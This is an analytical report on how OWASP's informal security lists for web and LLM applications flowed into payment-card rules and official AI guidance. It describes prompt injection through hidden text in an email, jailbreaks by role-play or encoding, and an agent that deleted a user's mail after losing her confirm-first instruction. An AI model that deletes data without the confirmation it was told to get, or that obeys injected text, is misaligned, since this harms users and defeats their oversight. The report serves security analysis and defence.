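# How informal industry channels spread practices in language model security

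## Background: security guidance, official rules and AI safety

Language model security is the work of protecting software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, against people who attack or misuse it. The field is only a few years old, and its best-known problem, prompt injection, was named in 2022. Practitioners published much of the early guidance through blog posts, conference talks and volunteer bodies such as the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Governments, standards committees and corporate buyers have since issued documents on the same problems. Some of these draw on the informal guidance, and others may only appear to. Telling them apart requires a few definitions and a rule for weighing evidence.

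### One email assistant, three kinds of failure

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so developers build applications around it to make it do anything else. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern. The application takes a request in ordinary language, the model turns it into a plan, and the software carries out the plan through tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message.

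Suppose a company uses an AI assistant that reads an employee's email and can send replies. The developer has given it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its job. When the employee asks it to answer a supplier's question, the software combines the system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's email into one text and passes it to the model. The model writes a reply and calls the tool that sends it.

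Joining the developer's instructions and the supplier's email into one text creates a weakness. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. If the email contains a line in white type telling the assistant to attach a competitor's price list, the model may follow that line as readily as the developer's instructions. Such a line is a prompt injection, which is text that reaches a language model and makes it behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. The attacker needs only the employee's email address, not access to the assistant.

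Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an employee has nothing to gain from attacking an assistant that can see only what the employee can see. An outsider, however, could use the assistant to leak plans, write to a colleague in the employee's name to get something approved, or delete a message before anyone reads it. Developers could properly fix SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix and advises developers to limit the damage instead.

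A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Here the adversary is the employee, who might disguise a request for malware with role-play or an encoding to get the assistant to comply. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tests for this by giving a system a hazardous request plainly, then in disguise, and checking whether it behaves worse the second time. The supplier's injected email, by contrast, needs no forbidden content, since attaching files is part of the assistant's normal work. People confuse the two often enough that Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

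The assistant can also do damage without being attacked. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her mailbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had behaved well on a small test mailbox. According to Yue, as reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the real mailbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, in which a long-running agent compresses its earlier text to free up room, and the agent lost her instruction to confirm first.

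A less dramatic case more closely resembles the company assistant. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, a bug that came to light in January 2026 let Microsoft's office chatbot summarise confidential messages in users' Sent and Draft folders, despite labels that should have blocked it. Both cases are failures without an attacker, in which harm comes from error, poor design or the system's own conduct.

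### AI security and AI safety

AI security is the protection of an AI system and its data against people who attack or misuse it. AI safety is the prevention of harm from an AI system, whether or not an attacker is involved. By these definitions, security is largely a part of safety. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, relates the two in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly broad, covering malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

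The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) opens its definitions by complaining that people use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" inconsistently. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose dividing the field by intent, with accidents under safety and attacks under security. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect that noise has garbled it. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Tools for one job can also fail at the other in email assistants. For example, a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail would not have helped Yue.

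*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) distinguishes safety from security differently. The international guide for standards writers defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security means enforcing a policy. A system's owner decides which states the system may enter, and any entry into a forbidden state is a breach. If the company's policy lets the assistant write only to existing contacts, an assistant that misreads a contract and gives a customer the wrong cancellation date has followed the policy but still caused harm. Under this definition, the Microsoft bug was a security failure because it broke the owner's rules, whereas a definition of security that requires an attacker would make it a safety failure.

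Safety and security overlap in their causes as well as their definitions. Lin and colleagues give examples in both directions: an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that trusts its input too readily is easier to manipulate. Some remedies overlap too. Removing the email assistant's ability to delete messages protects against both malicious emails and malfunctions. OWASP calls the underlying fault excessive agency, meaning that a developer has given a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. A confirmation step also helps in both cases, provided that ordinary software outside the model enforces it, whereas Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the prompt. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies her case under both safety and digital security.

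Guidance about attacks can reasonably leave out accidents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that design flaws also cause failures without an adversary, but excludes those flaws from its scope. This would be a problem if a buyer or regulator mistook a list of attacks for a full account of what can go wrong.

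Governments have meanwhile moved away from the word "safety" in naming their AI institutes. Kiribuchi and colleagues record that the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that in June of that year the United States announced a plan to turn its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A name is weak evidence of what an institute does, but Singhal interprets the British change as a real shift of focus towards national security and crime.

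### The ladder from blog post to law

A practice can start as one person's advice and become a legal duty. The stages in between differ in how binding they are and who can change the text.

| Rung | Who can change it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or talk | The author, at any time | Persuasion only |
| Community list | The volunteers who maintain it | None formally, though readers may treat it as a reference |
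| Testing tool | Its developers | Determines what a test looks for |
| Buyer's questionnaire | The buyer | A seller with poor answers can lose the sale |
| Formal standard | A standards body, by consensus | Voluntary, unless a contract or a law relies on it |
| Law | A legislature | Binding |

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a community list, is an awareness document with no pass mark, audit procedure or legal force. The OECD's catalogue entry, *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, describes it as imposing no rules or certification requirements. Such a list can gain practical force even if its text doesn't change. In April 2024 OWASP followed it with a checklist for heads of security, and that October with a catalogue that matches security products to the risks on the list. If a company tests its assistant with a tool built around those risks, the results may be grouped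 under the same headings, and a failure that fits none of them may not appear. Once a buyer copies the headings into a supplier questionnaire, they help determine which supplier wins the contract.

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's law on standard-setting, lists consensus and voluntary application among the founding principles of standardisation, and the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) defines a standard as a specification with which compliance is "not compulsory". Two of the three European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work through national representation, while interested organisations take part directly in the third, ETSI. Organisations have more reason to follow a harmonised standard, because once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

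A document is not binding just because someone in government wrote it. David C works for a government agency, but nobody is required to follow his post. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote to the NIST taxonomy that it has no legal effect. The law can also make a private document binding. California requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish and follow safety frameworks, which, as Singhal stresses, the developers write themselves.

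### Four grades of evidence

When an official document looks like an earlier informal one, four kinds of evidence bear on whether the first influenced the second. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Copied text: the later document repeats the earlier one's wording, or an arrangement too odd to arise twice.
2. Explicit citation: the later document names the earlier one as a source.
3. The same people in both places: someone who worked on the earlier document also worked on the later one.
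4. Mere resemblance: the two documents cover similar ground in a similar way.

David C's post is a clear example of citation. It links to Willison's 2022 post on prompt injection, the OWASP list and an ETSI standard. David C also thanks Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, for discussions, which comes close to having the same people in both places. A citation shows that the author knew of a document, but it is much weaker evidence that the document changed what the author wrote. Shared staff show only that ideas could have passed between the two places.

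Some cases fall between the grades. Willison's definition of prompt injection includes the phrase "concatenating untrusted user input with a trusted prompt constructed by the application's developer", and the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues has "concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt constructed by a higher-trust party". Willison also objected, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note on an earlier edition of the NIST report, that NIST had wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection, and the 2025 glossary defines the two separately. These matches suggest influence, but the glossary entry gives no source and there are few ways to word a short technical definition, so it is safer to call this a strong resemblance than proven copying.

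Ordinary resemblance is much weaker evidence that one document drew on another, because teams that read the same research tend to produce similar lists independently. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort attacks on AI systems into eleven types and include two crosswalks, which are tables that match the entries of one framework to those of another. Most of their types have a counterpart in the NIST taxonomy and in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks from the US non-profit MITRE. The tables alone do not show whether they worked from NIST, from MITRE or from the research papers behind both. They settle part of the question by stating that they relied on the NIST report and on many of the sources that report cites. The NIST report itself grew out of a literature review, with more than 400 references.

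Probability makes the point more exact. After someone notices a resemblance, the odds that one document borrowed from the other are:

odds after = odds before × P(resemblance if borrowed) ÷ P(resemblance if not borrowed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of borrowing start even, that borrowing would produce similar lists 90% of the time, and that shared reading alone would produce them 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the probability of borrowing rises from 50% to about 55%. A distinctive shared mistake is much stronger evidence. If borrowing would reproduce it 30% of the time and coincidence 1% of the time, the ratio is 30, and the probability rises from 50% to about 97%.

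### The question

The question is whether buyers, standards committees and lawmakers adopted the security practitioner's outlook as these practices moved from informal guidance into official rules, and so came to treat a safe AI system as one that withstands attackers.

To show that this route narrowed the idea of safe AI, one would need evidence that officials borrowed from the informal lists, a gap in the official text where failures without an attacker should be covered, and some reason to think that the borrowing caused the gap. Evidence of borrowing alone would not be enough, because officials could borrow heavily from OWASP and still deal well with accidents such as deleted inboxes. They could also leave accidents out for their own reasons, as NIST did in a taxonomy whose subject is attacks. The informal lists are not purely about attackers either. Excessive agency rose from sixth place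 to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Lock-in, where an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even if a better one exists, is a stronger claim. It would also require evidence that the difficulty of change keeps the gap open.

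## An earlier case: the OWASP web list and payment card rules

OWASP's best-known publication is the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security problems in web applications. Volunteers first issued it in 2003. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that they have revised it every three to four years since. By the end of 2004, Visa had copied the list's headings into the rules for businesses that handle payment cards. This case is the best available guide to what happens to a volunteer list over two decades inside a formal standard, because guidance on language models is too new to show that.

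### How ten headings became a requirement

According to InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities*, unsophisticated attackers could exploit the flaws on the first list with easily available tools. The second edition, OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004), changed little. Its entries include injection flaws, where an attacker slips commands into data that the application passes to another system, and cross-site scripting, where a website delivers an attacker's script to a visitor's browser.

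Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), dated 15 December 2004, applied to every merchant and service provider that stored, processed or transmitted card data. The card networks enforced it through contracts. Under Requirement 6.5, these businesses had to develop web software using secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's, and the requirement cited the OWASP Top 10 by its full title. It also listed ten vulnerabilities they had to prevent. These were the ten headings of OWASP's 2004 list, in the same order and with slight changes of wording, which is convincing evidence that Visa copied them.

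OWASP and Visa also had personal contact. In *PCI*, a message to a security mailing list, Andrew van der Stock (2005) recalled seeing a draft of the standard while discussing his section on credit card handling with Visa. The section was for the OWASP Guide, a manual on secure web development much longer than the Top 10. He was delighted that the standard named the Top 10 and planned to edit his section to match the final version.

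The payment card rules soon influenced the OWASP list in turn. Van der Stock led the next edition of the Top 10, OWASP (2007), which gave cryptography two places that the raw vulnerability data did not support. One stated reason was that weak cryptography caused compliance problems under PCI DSS.

American regulators had noticed the list even earlier. OWASP reproduces a December 2003 speech in which Howard Beales, head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), recommended such "consensus lists" to overwhelmed businesses. He added that a company that eliminated all ten vulnerabilities would still have work to do. On its 2004 page, OWASP goes further than this passage, claiming that the FTC "strongly recommends" the list to all companies. OWASP also claims that the US Defense Information Systems Agency had listed the Top 10 among the best practices for certifying military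 systems.

The FTC's interest had less force than Visa's rule. The agency acts against unfair and deceptive practices case by case, and had brought 47 cybersecurity cases by the time DFRLab published *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024). Praise in a speech does not require a company to follow a particular list. Slides from an FTC event for businesses, *Start with Security*, mention OWASP only as one of several community resources.

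### From awareness document to audit

OWASP's leaders at first encouraged companies to treat the list as a standard. Jeff Williams, who led the 2004 edition, urged organisations to adopt it immediately as "a minimum standard for web application security". This changed once the card networks took up the idea. In December 2005 a volunteer posting as mike.owasp (2005), in *New OWASP project*, warned that the networks planned to make compliance with the Top 10 part of passing a scan or audit. The volunteer wrote that the list was "neither comprehensive nor testable in a pass/fail methodology" and that OWASP should draw up criteria that were both. The 2007 edition, which Williams co-wrote, carried a warning that it was "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard".

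A heading such as "broken access control" is easy to remember but hard to test, because it covers every way a user might reach something they shouldn't, and no fixed set of checks can rule them all out. In later advice on using the list as a standard, OWASP gives logging as an example. A scanner can spot that an application keeps no logs, but it may be unable to tell whether existing logs would record a serious breach.

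The standard nonetheless formatted the headings as a test. Version 1.2.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2009), listed a testing procedure beside each of the ten headings, with columns marked "In Place" and "Not in Place". By 2009, the Council, which the card networks had set up to run the standard, had replaced the 2004 headings with the 2007 ones, again in OWASP's order.

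To fill in the columns, an assessor read the company's development procedures, interviewed a sample of developers and checked that the company had processes to prevent each flaw. This mostly tested how the company worked, and a company with good procedures can still release a vulnerable website. Other requirements in the standard dealt more directly with the software. Someone other than the author had to review custom code before release. For public-facing websites, the company had to either get a specialist security review at least once a year and after any change, or use a web application firewall, which filters out known attacks before they reach the site. Slides from an OWASP conference (OWASP, 2006) show that an earlier version of the standard had introduced a similar choice as good practice and would make it compulsory after June 2008.

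Readers tended to simplify the guidance. SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* describes the early version as a demand that companies test all their web-facing applications for the Top 10. Visa had asked for more than that. It wanted software built on secure coding guidelines, and the OWASP Guide covered at least 300 issues. The later standard made the narrower reading more accurate. By version 3.2.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018), a company that chose the specialist review had to make sure the review covered every vulnerability listed under Requirement 6.5.

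OWASP now tells anyone who wants to use the Top 10 as a coding or testing standard that "it is the bare minimum and just a starting point". It recommends its Application Security Verification Standard instead, which is designed for testing. It also discourages vendors from claiming that their tools cover the whole Top 10, because no tool can.

A short list did limited damage here because it was a small part of a much larger standard. *Performing Code Reviews to PCI Requirements*, from the security testing firm NetSPI, matches the Top 10 to the card rules and finds that the list does not cover the duty to delete sensitive card data after a payment goes through. Visa's first version of the standard covered that duty under a separate requirement. It had twelve requirements in all, including rules on firewalls, physical access and activity logs that a buyer using only the Top 10 would have missed.

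### How the wording loosened

For a time, the payment card rules were tied more closely to OWASP than Visa had tied them. A note in version 1.2.1 of the standard required companies to use the current version of OWASP's guide if OWASP updated it. In a blog post, *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10*, the practitioner Coates (2009) concluded that the next Top 10 would replace the ten items in the standard as soon as OWASP finalised it. The note referred to OWASP's "guide", so other readings were possible. But if Coates was right, a group of volunteers could change what merchants around the world had to do without the card networks approving the new text.

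The PCI Security Standards Council ended the arrangement in October 2010. It had announced in its *PCI DSS 2.0 and PA-DSS 2.0 Summary of Changes* that it would expand its examples of secure coding standards "to include more than OWASP", and classed the change as a clarification. Version 2.0, published as *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010), named OWASP's guide alongside two other sources and required companies to follow current best practice. The security company Qualys wrote in *PCI DSS 2.0 Published* (2010) that "DSS 2.0 is not tied to OWASP guidelines anymore."

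The Council also brought back buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into memory than the space allows. OWASP had dropped them in 2007 as a matter for specialists outside web security, but the Council was now applying one set of coding rules to all applications. The Council added a catch-all item for any other vulnerability that a company had itself ranked as high risk.

The Council was still copying OWASP's text eight years after it had loosened the formal tie. The 2018 version says that cross-site scripting lets attackers "hijack user sessions, deface web sites, possibly introduce worms, etc.", which is word for word what OWASP had written in 2007. Its explanations of injection and several other flaws also match OWASP's almost exactly. Anyone who tracked only the mentions of OWASP would have underestimated how much the Council took from it.

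Version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) lists broad families of attack, such as attacks on cryptography, access control and business logic, instead of the coding flaws listed in earlier versions. The secure coding requirement no longer names OWASP, but guidance beside neighbouring requirements still recommends OWASP's code review guide and risk-rating method.

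### Did the early list lock anything in?

If the card rules had frozen the Top 10, its categories should have stayed much the same. The table compares the two editions that the card standard copied with the eighth, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The numbers are ranks, and a dash means the edition has no separate category for the subject.

| Subject | 2004 | 2007 | 2025 |
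|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2 | 4 and 10 | 1 |
| Configuration | 10 | – | 2 |
| Software supply chain | – | – | 3 |
| Cryptography | 8 | 8 and 9 | 4 |
| Injection | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Insecure design | – | – | 6 |
| Authentication | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Software and data integrity | – | – | 8 |
| Logging and alerting | – | – | 9 |
| Error handling | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 1 | Within injection |
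| Unvalidated input | 1 | – | – |
| Buffer overflow | 5 | – | – |
| Denial of service | 9 | – | – |
| Malicious file execution | – | 3 | – |
| Cross-site request forgery | – | 5 | – |

Six of the ten subjects from 2004 still have their own categories. This may be because the problems have lasted. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested for the 2025 edition had a given access control weakness or a related one in the same category. The history of the configuration category, however, suggests that the list is not frozen. OWASP dropped it in 2007 because it ranked too low in the vulnerability data, and it now ranks second.

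Insecure design is the more worrying case because OWASP added it only in 2021, eighteen years after the first list. A design flaw is a mistake in the plan, so a website can be insecure even if programmers implement the plan perfectly. For example, the plan might let anyone who knows a customer's date of birth reset that customer's password.

OWASP's methods explain much of the delay. The 2007 edition drew on MITRE's figures for reported vulnerabilities, and OWASP acknowledged that this biased the list towards whatever security researchers were discovering. OWASP describes the 2025 edition's data as largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and says elsewhere that most forms of testing can't detect insecure design. To compensate, it now fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners. The card rules may have worsened the bias, since companies that must test for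 the listed flaws will produce more data about them, but the editions alone can't show whether this happened.

The card standard was also late to address design. Its 2018 list covered "common coding vulnerabilities", while the 2024 version requires developers to have training in secure design and its guidance mentions attempts to exploit design flaws. It still focuses on flaws that someone might exploit, which is reasonable for rules meant to stop criminals stealing card numbers. OWASP's list has gone slightly further, with a new 2025 category for software that mishandles abnormal conditions, including logical errors, but it still treats these as security risks.

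The case for lock-in is weak in the standard's text, because the Council loosened its tie to the OWASP list within six years of Visa's first version and later reorganised the whole requirement. The case is stronger in everyday practice. OWASP complains that organisations have used the Top 10 as a de facto standard since 2003, and they still do, although OWASP's verification standard is better suited to the job. But ten headings are much quicker to learn than a full verification standard, so many companies may just prefer the easier option, which would not be lock-in.

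### Did compliance make merchants safer?

Passing an assessment did not guarantee security. Hannaford Bros., an American supermarket chain, passed its PCI audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers to hackers, which led to more than 2,000 cases of fraud, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Best Practices for Maintaining PCI DSS Compliance* describes breached organisations that had passed their previous assessment but were no longer compliant when they were attacked.

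That may be true, but it is hard to test. Investigators who examine a company after a breach already know that something went wrong, and they will usually find a requirement the company had failed to meet. A breach can't be evidence against the standard if it is always taken as proof of a lapse. The Hannaford breach doesn't show that the standard was useless either, because nobody knows how many attacks the standard prevented at other companies.

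A better test would compare similar merchants that had to comply at different times, counting breaches through their websites before and after their deadlines. The June 2008 deadline for reviews or firewalls could make this comparison possible. Researchers would still need to separate the effect of the rules from that of better programming tools. OWASP's 2025 edition, for instance, suggests that standard login frameworks are reducing authentication failures, and those frameworks help a website whether or not anyone audits it.

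## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications applies the format of OWASP's web list to software built on large language models. OWASP has published three editions, in 2023, November 2024 and August 2026. Volunteers ranked the entries in the first two by judgement alone. For the 2026 edition they also counted recorded incidents, and the counts differed sharply from practitioners' views on prompt injection and misinformation.

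### How a weekend draft became a list

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote the first draft of the list alone over a weekend in spring 2023. He describes the process in "The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications", a chapter of his O'Reilly book on language model security. He had found plenty of research on AI security in general but little organised work on language models. He collected papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a top ten for language models in a similar format.

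Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP and the author of its original web list, to find out whether it looked novel and worth pursuing. He didn't mention that a machine had written most of it. Williams encouraged him, but he was also Wilson's colleague, the chief technology officer at Contrast Security, so this was an informal opinion and not an outside review.

A much larger group then reworked the draft. OWASP approved the project in May 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, and Wilson led 15 core members, more than 100 active contributors and a wider community of over 400. Contributors had proposed more than 45 vulnerabilities by version 0.5, and the group cut these to ten for version 1.0. ChatGPT's draft therefore explains the list's format better than its content. Comparing Wilson's first version with version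 1.0 would show how much of ChatGPT's selection remained.

John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, explained the order to the magazine. Prompt injection came first because developers face it whichever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugin design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins, which are add-ons that let a model use other software. This is largely a ranking by how many applications are exposed to each risk. Readers can learn little from it about how often attackers succeed or how much damage they do, and in 2023 there was not much evidence on either. Wilson later told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks had been purely theoretical when the list began.

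Wilson hoped that regulators and standards bodies would build on the list. In July 2023, before the list was finished, the US Department of Health and Human Services explicitly cited version 0.5 in an advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector. The advisory did not oblige hospitals to do anything.

### Three editions

Wilson and Sotiropoulos did not expect the ten entries to change, and planned a second version for early 2024. OWASP did not release it until November, and labelled it the 2025 edition. To prepare it, the team surveyed people who work on application security. Wilson wanted to learn about emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data", according to a post on malware.news.

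The third edition came out at the start of August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, notes that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. Anyone who checked only that page would have used the old ranking.

The table gives each entry's rank in the three editions. A dash means that the edition had no separate entry for the subject.

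| Entry, with earlier names | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who should not have it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain (2023: supply chain vulnerabilities) | A model or component from elsewhere is faulty or tampered with | 5 | 3 | 4 |
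| Data and model poisoning (2023: training data poisoning) | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model's behaviour | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | People or software act on a believable wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | Instructions and other text hidden from the user leak out | – | 7 | 8 |
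| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search system that finds documents for the model | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (2023: insecure output handling) | An application passes on the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | An add-on accepts unsafe requests from the model | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model | 10 | – | – |

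Other entries absorbed the two that disappeared. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI agents, places model theft under unbounded consumption and divides plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain. Some of the new names reflect a change of emphasis. For example, "misinformation" describes a fault in the output, whereas "overreliance" described the user's mistake of trusting the model too much. The 2025 edition's "system prompt leakage" covered only the developer's standing instructions, but its replacement also covers descriptions of the tools a model can use and policy documents the application retrieves for it.

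The volunteers kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition and reordered eight of them. They fitted newer problems into existing entries. Instructions hidden in images or audio now come under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants comes under improper output handling. Respan reports that they did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain.

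A change in rank is easy to misread. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because the entries above it had become more urgent. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the new edition by the web security company Invicti, calls excessive agency's rise from sixth to third the biggest climb on the list, but unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth.

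The reordering causes trouble because OWASP includes each entry's rank in its identifier. "LLM06" meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption in 2026. Respan warns that anyone who tied a test suite or security questionnaire to the 2025 numbers now has labels that point to the wrong risks. Companies that copied the numbers have to do a little work to switch, which is the kind of work that can produce lock-in, but OWASP's volunteers remain free to change the list.

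The 2026 edition also has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine frameworks. Three of these are OWASP's own, and the others include frameworks from NIST and MITRE. The appendix helps companies that already follow NIST's guidance use the list. It shows that OWASP's volunteers read NIST's work, but it isn't evidence that NIST took anything from OWASP.

### A separate list for agents

OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its list for language models covers models used as components of an application, while the new list covers agents, which can call tools, remember things between sessions and affect other systems. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the risks on the agent list include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents.

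OWASP's list for LLM applications, which treats the model as a component, overlaps in practice with its list for agents, which treats the model as an actor. A company's email assistant is a component while it drafts replies for an employee to check, but becomes an actor once it can send messages, remember earlier exchanges and chase late suppliers without being asked. Excessive agency arises only when a model can take actions, yet it has stayed on the list for components, and OWASP moved it up to third eight months after giving agents their own list. The deletion of Summer Yue's email could reasonably be classified as excessive agency under one list or rogue agents under the other, and OWASP advises reading both.

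Excessive agency doesn't require an attacker, because the weakness, as Respan summarises it, allows damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave. For example, a mailbox tool that only needs to read messages may also be able to send them, or a high-impact action may go ahead without anyone confirming it. OWASP wants ordinary software outside the model to hold the credentials and check each sensitive request before it goes through.

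The 2026 edition takes the same approach throughout. It tells developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build a system in which nothing important breaks when the model fails. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 the community thought prompt injection was similar to SQL injection, which careful programmers could largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

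Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle but expects companies to misapply it. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance as they would fixed code. He also argues that more gates and approval steps would stop the agent from finding and repairing its own weaknesses. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly, identify the cause and adapt. This is sensible for mistakes that someone can undo, but it does not help much once the agent has emailed a price list to a competitor. A limit on where the agent may send attachments could prevent that without requiring anyone to predict the agent's behaviour.

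### How OWASP added incident data

For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 incident records and built programs to sort them into categories. The programs could sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%, and the rest had too little detail. OWASP combined the results with the practitioners' vote, giving the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had never before had enough data to influence the ranking.

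Invicti mentions only public vulnerability databases as the source of the records, but ReversingLabs and Respan report that OWASP also used a database of harms involving AI. OWASP (2026) calls the whole collection "real-world AI security incidents" in its press release. The phrase fits both sources only loosely, because a vulnerability database lists flaws in products, many of which researchers found before anyone exploited them, and a harm database lists events in which something went wrong, with or without an attacker.

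The project leaders gave incidents a weight of only a quarter because the list is meant to express a consensus, and they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They also thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when practitioners' beliefs differed widely from the evidence. The caution is reasonable, but a third or a half would also have been defensible, and the choice had a large effect on the order.

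The vote and the incident records gave sensitive information disclosure similar rankings, and both supported ranking excessive agency higher. They differed widely on two entries. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten based on incidents alone. Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident counts.

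### How did prompt injection stay first?

The simplest way to apply the weights would be to average each entry's two ranks. For prompt injection, which was eleventh at best on incidents, that gives:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A lower score is better. An entry that came second on both measures would score 2, and one that came third on both would score 3, so either would rank above prompt injection. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second overall.

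Prompt injection could still win by this method, but only if the entries that came second, third and fourth in the vote ranked no higher than ninth, sixth and third on incidents, respectively. That is hard to reconcile with close agreement about the entry that finished second.

OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Ranks hide the size of a lead, so a narrow win and a landslide both count as first place. Suppose OWASP converted votes and incidents to scales from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a more serious risk. Prompt injection would stay ahead of a rival as long as:

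0.75 × its lead in the vote > 0.25 × its deficit on incidents

To rank above disclosure, prompt injection would need a lead in the vote of more than a third of its deficit on incidents. For example, if prompt injection hypothetically scored 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 on incidents, its weighted total would be 0.775. Disclosure, with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, would total 0.675.

Alternatively, the leaders may have used their judgement as well as the arithmetic. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because OWASP believes strong defences hold down the number of incidents. If Invicti is right, first place depends partly on an untested theory about the data. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the balance of vote and data determined every final position, in which case OWASP's point about defences is only a comment on the result. Both report the weights but not the formula. The vote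 totals and incident counts for each category would settle the question.

The published results also imply that OWASP counted at least one category that had as many incidents as prompt injection, or more, but did not get its own entry. Prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower on incidents, so at least ten other categories must have matched or outnumbered it, and the list has only nine other entries. That category could be one of the newer problems that the volunteers folded into existing entries. If they had counted injections hidden in images separately, for instance, prompt injection's own total would have been too low. It could also be a kind of failure that security practitioners do not consider their concern, which would matter more for the idea of safe AI that the list spreads.

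### Do strong defences explain the missing incidents?

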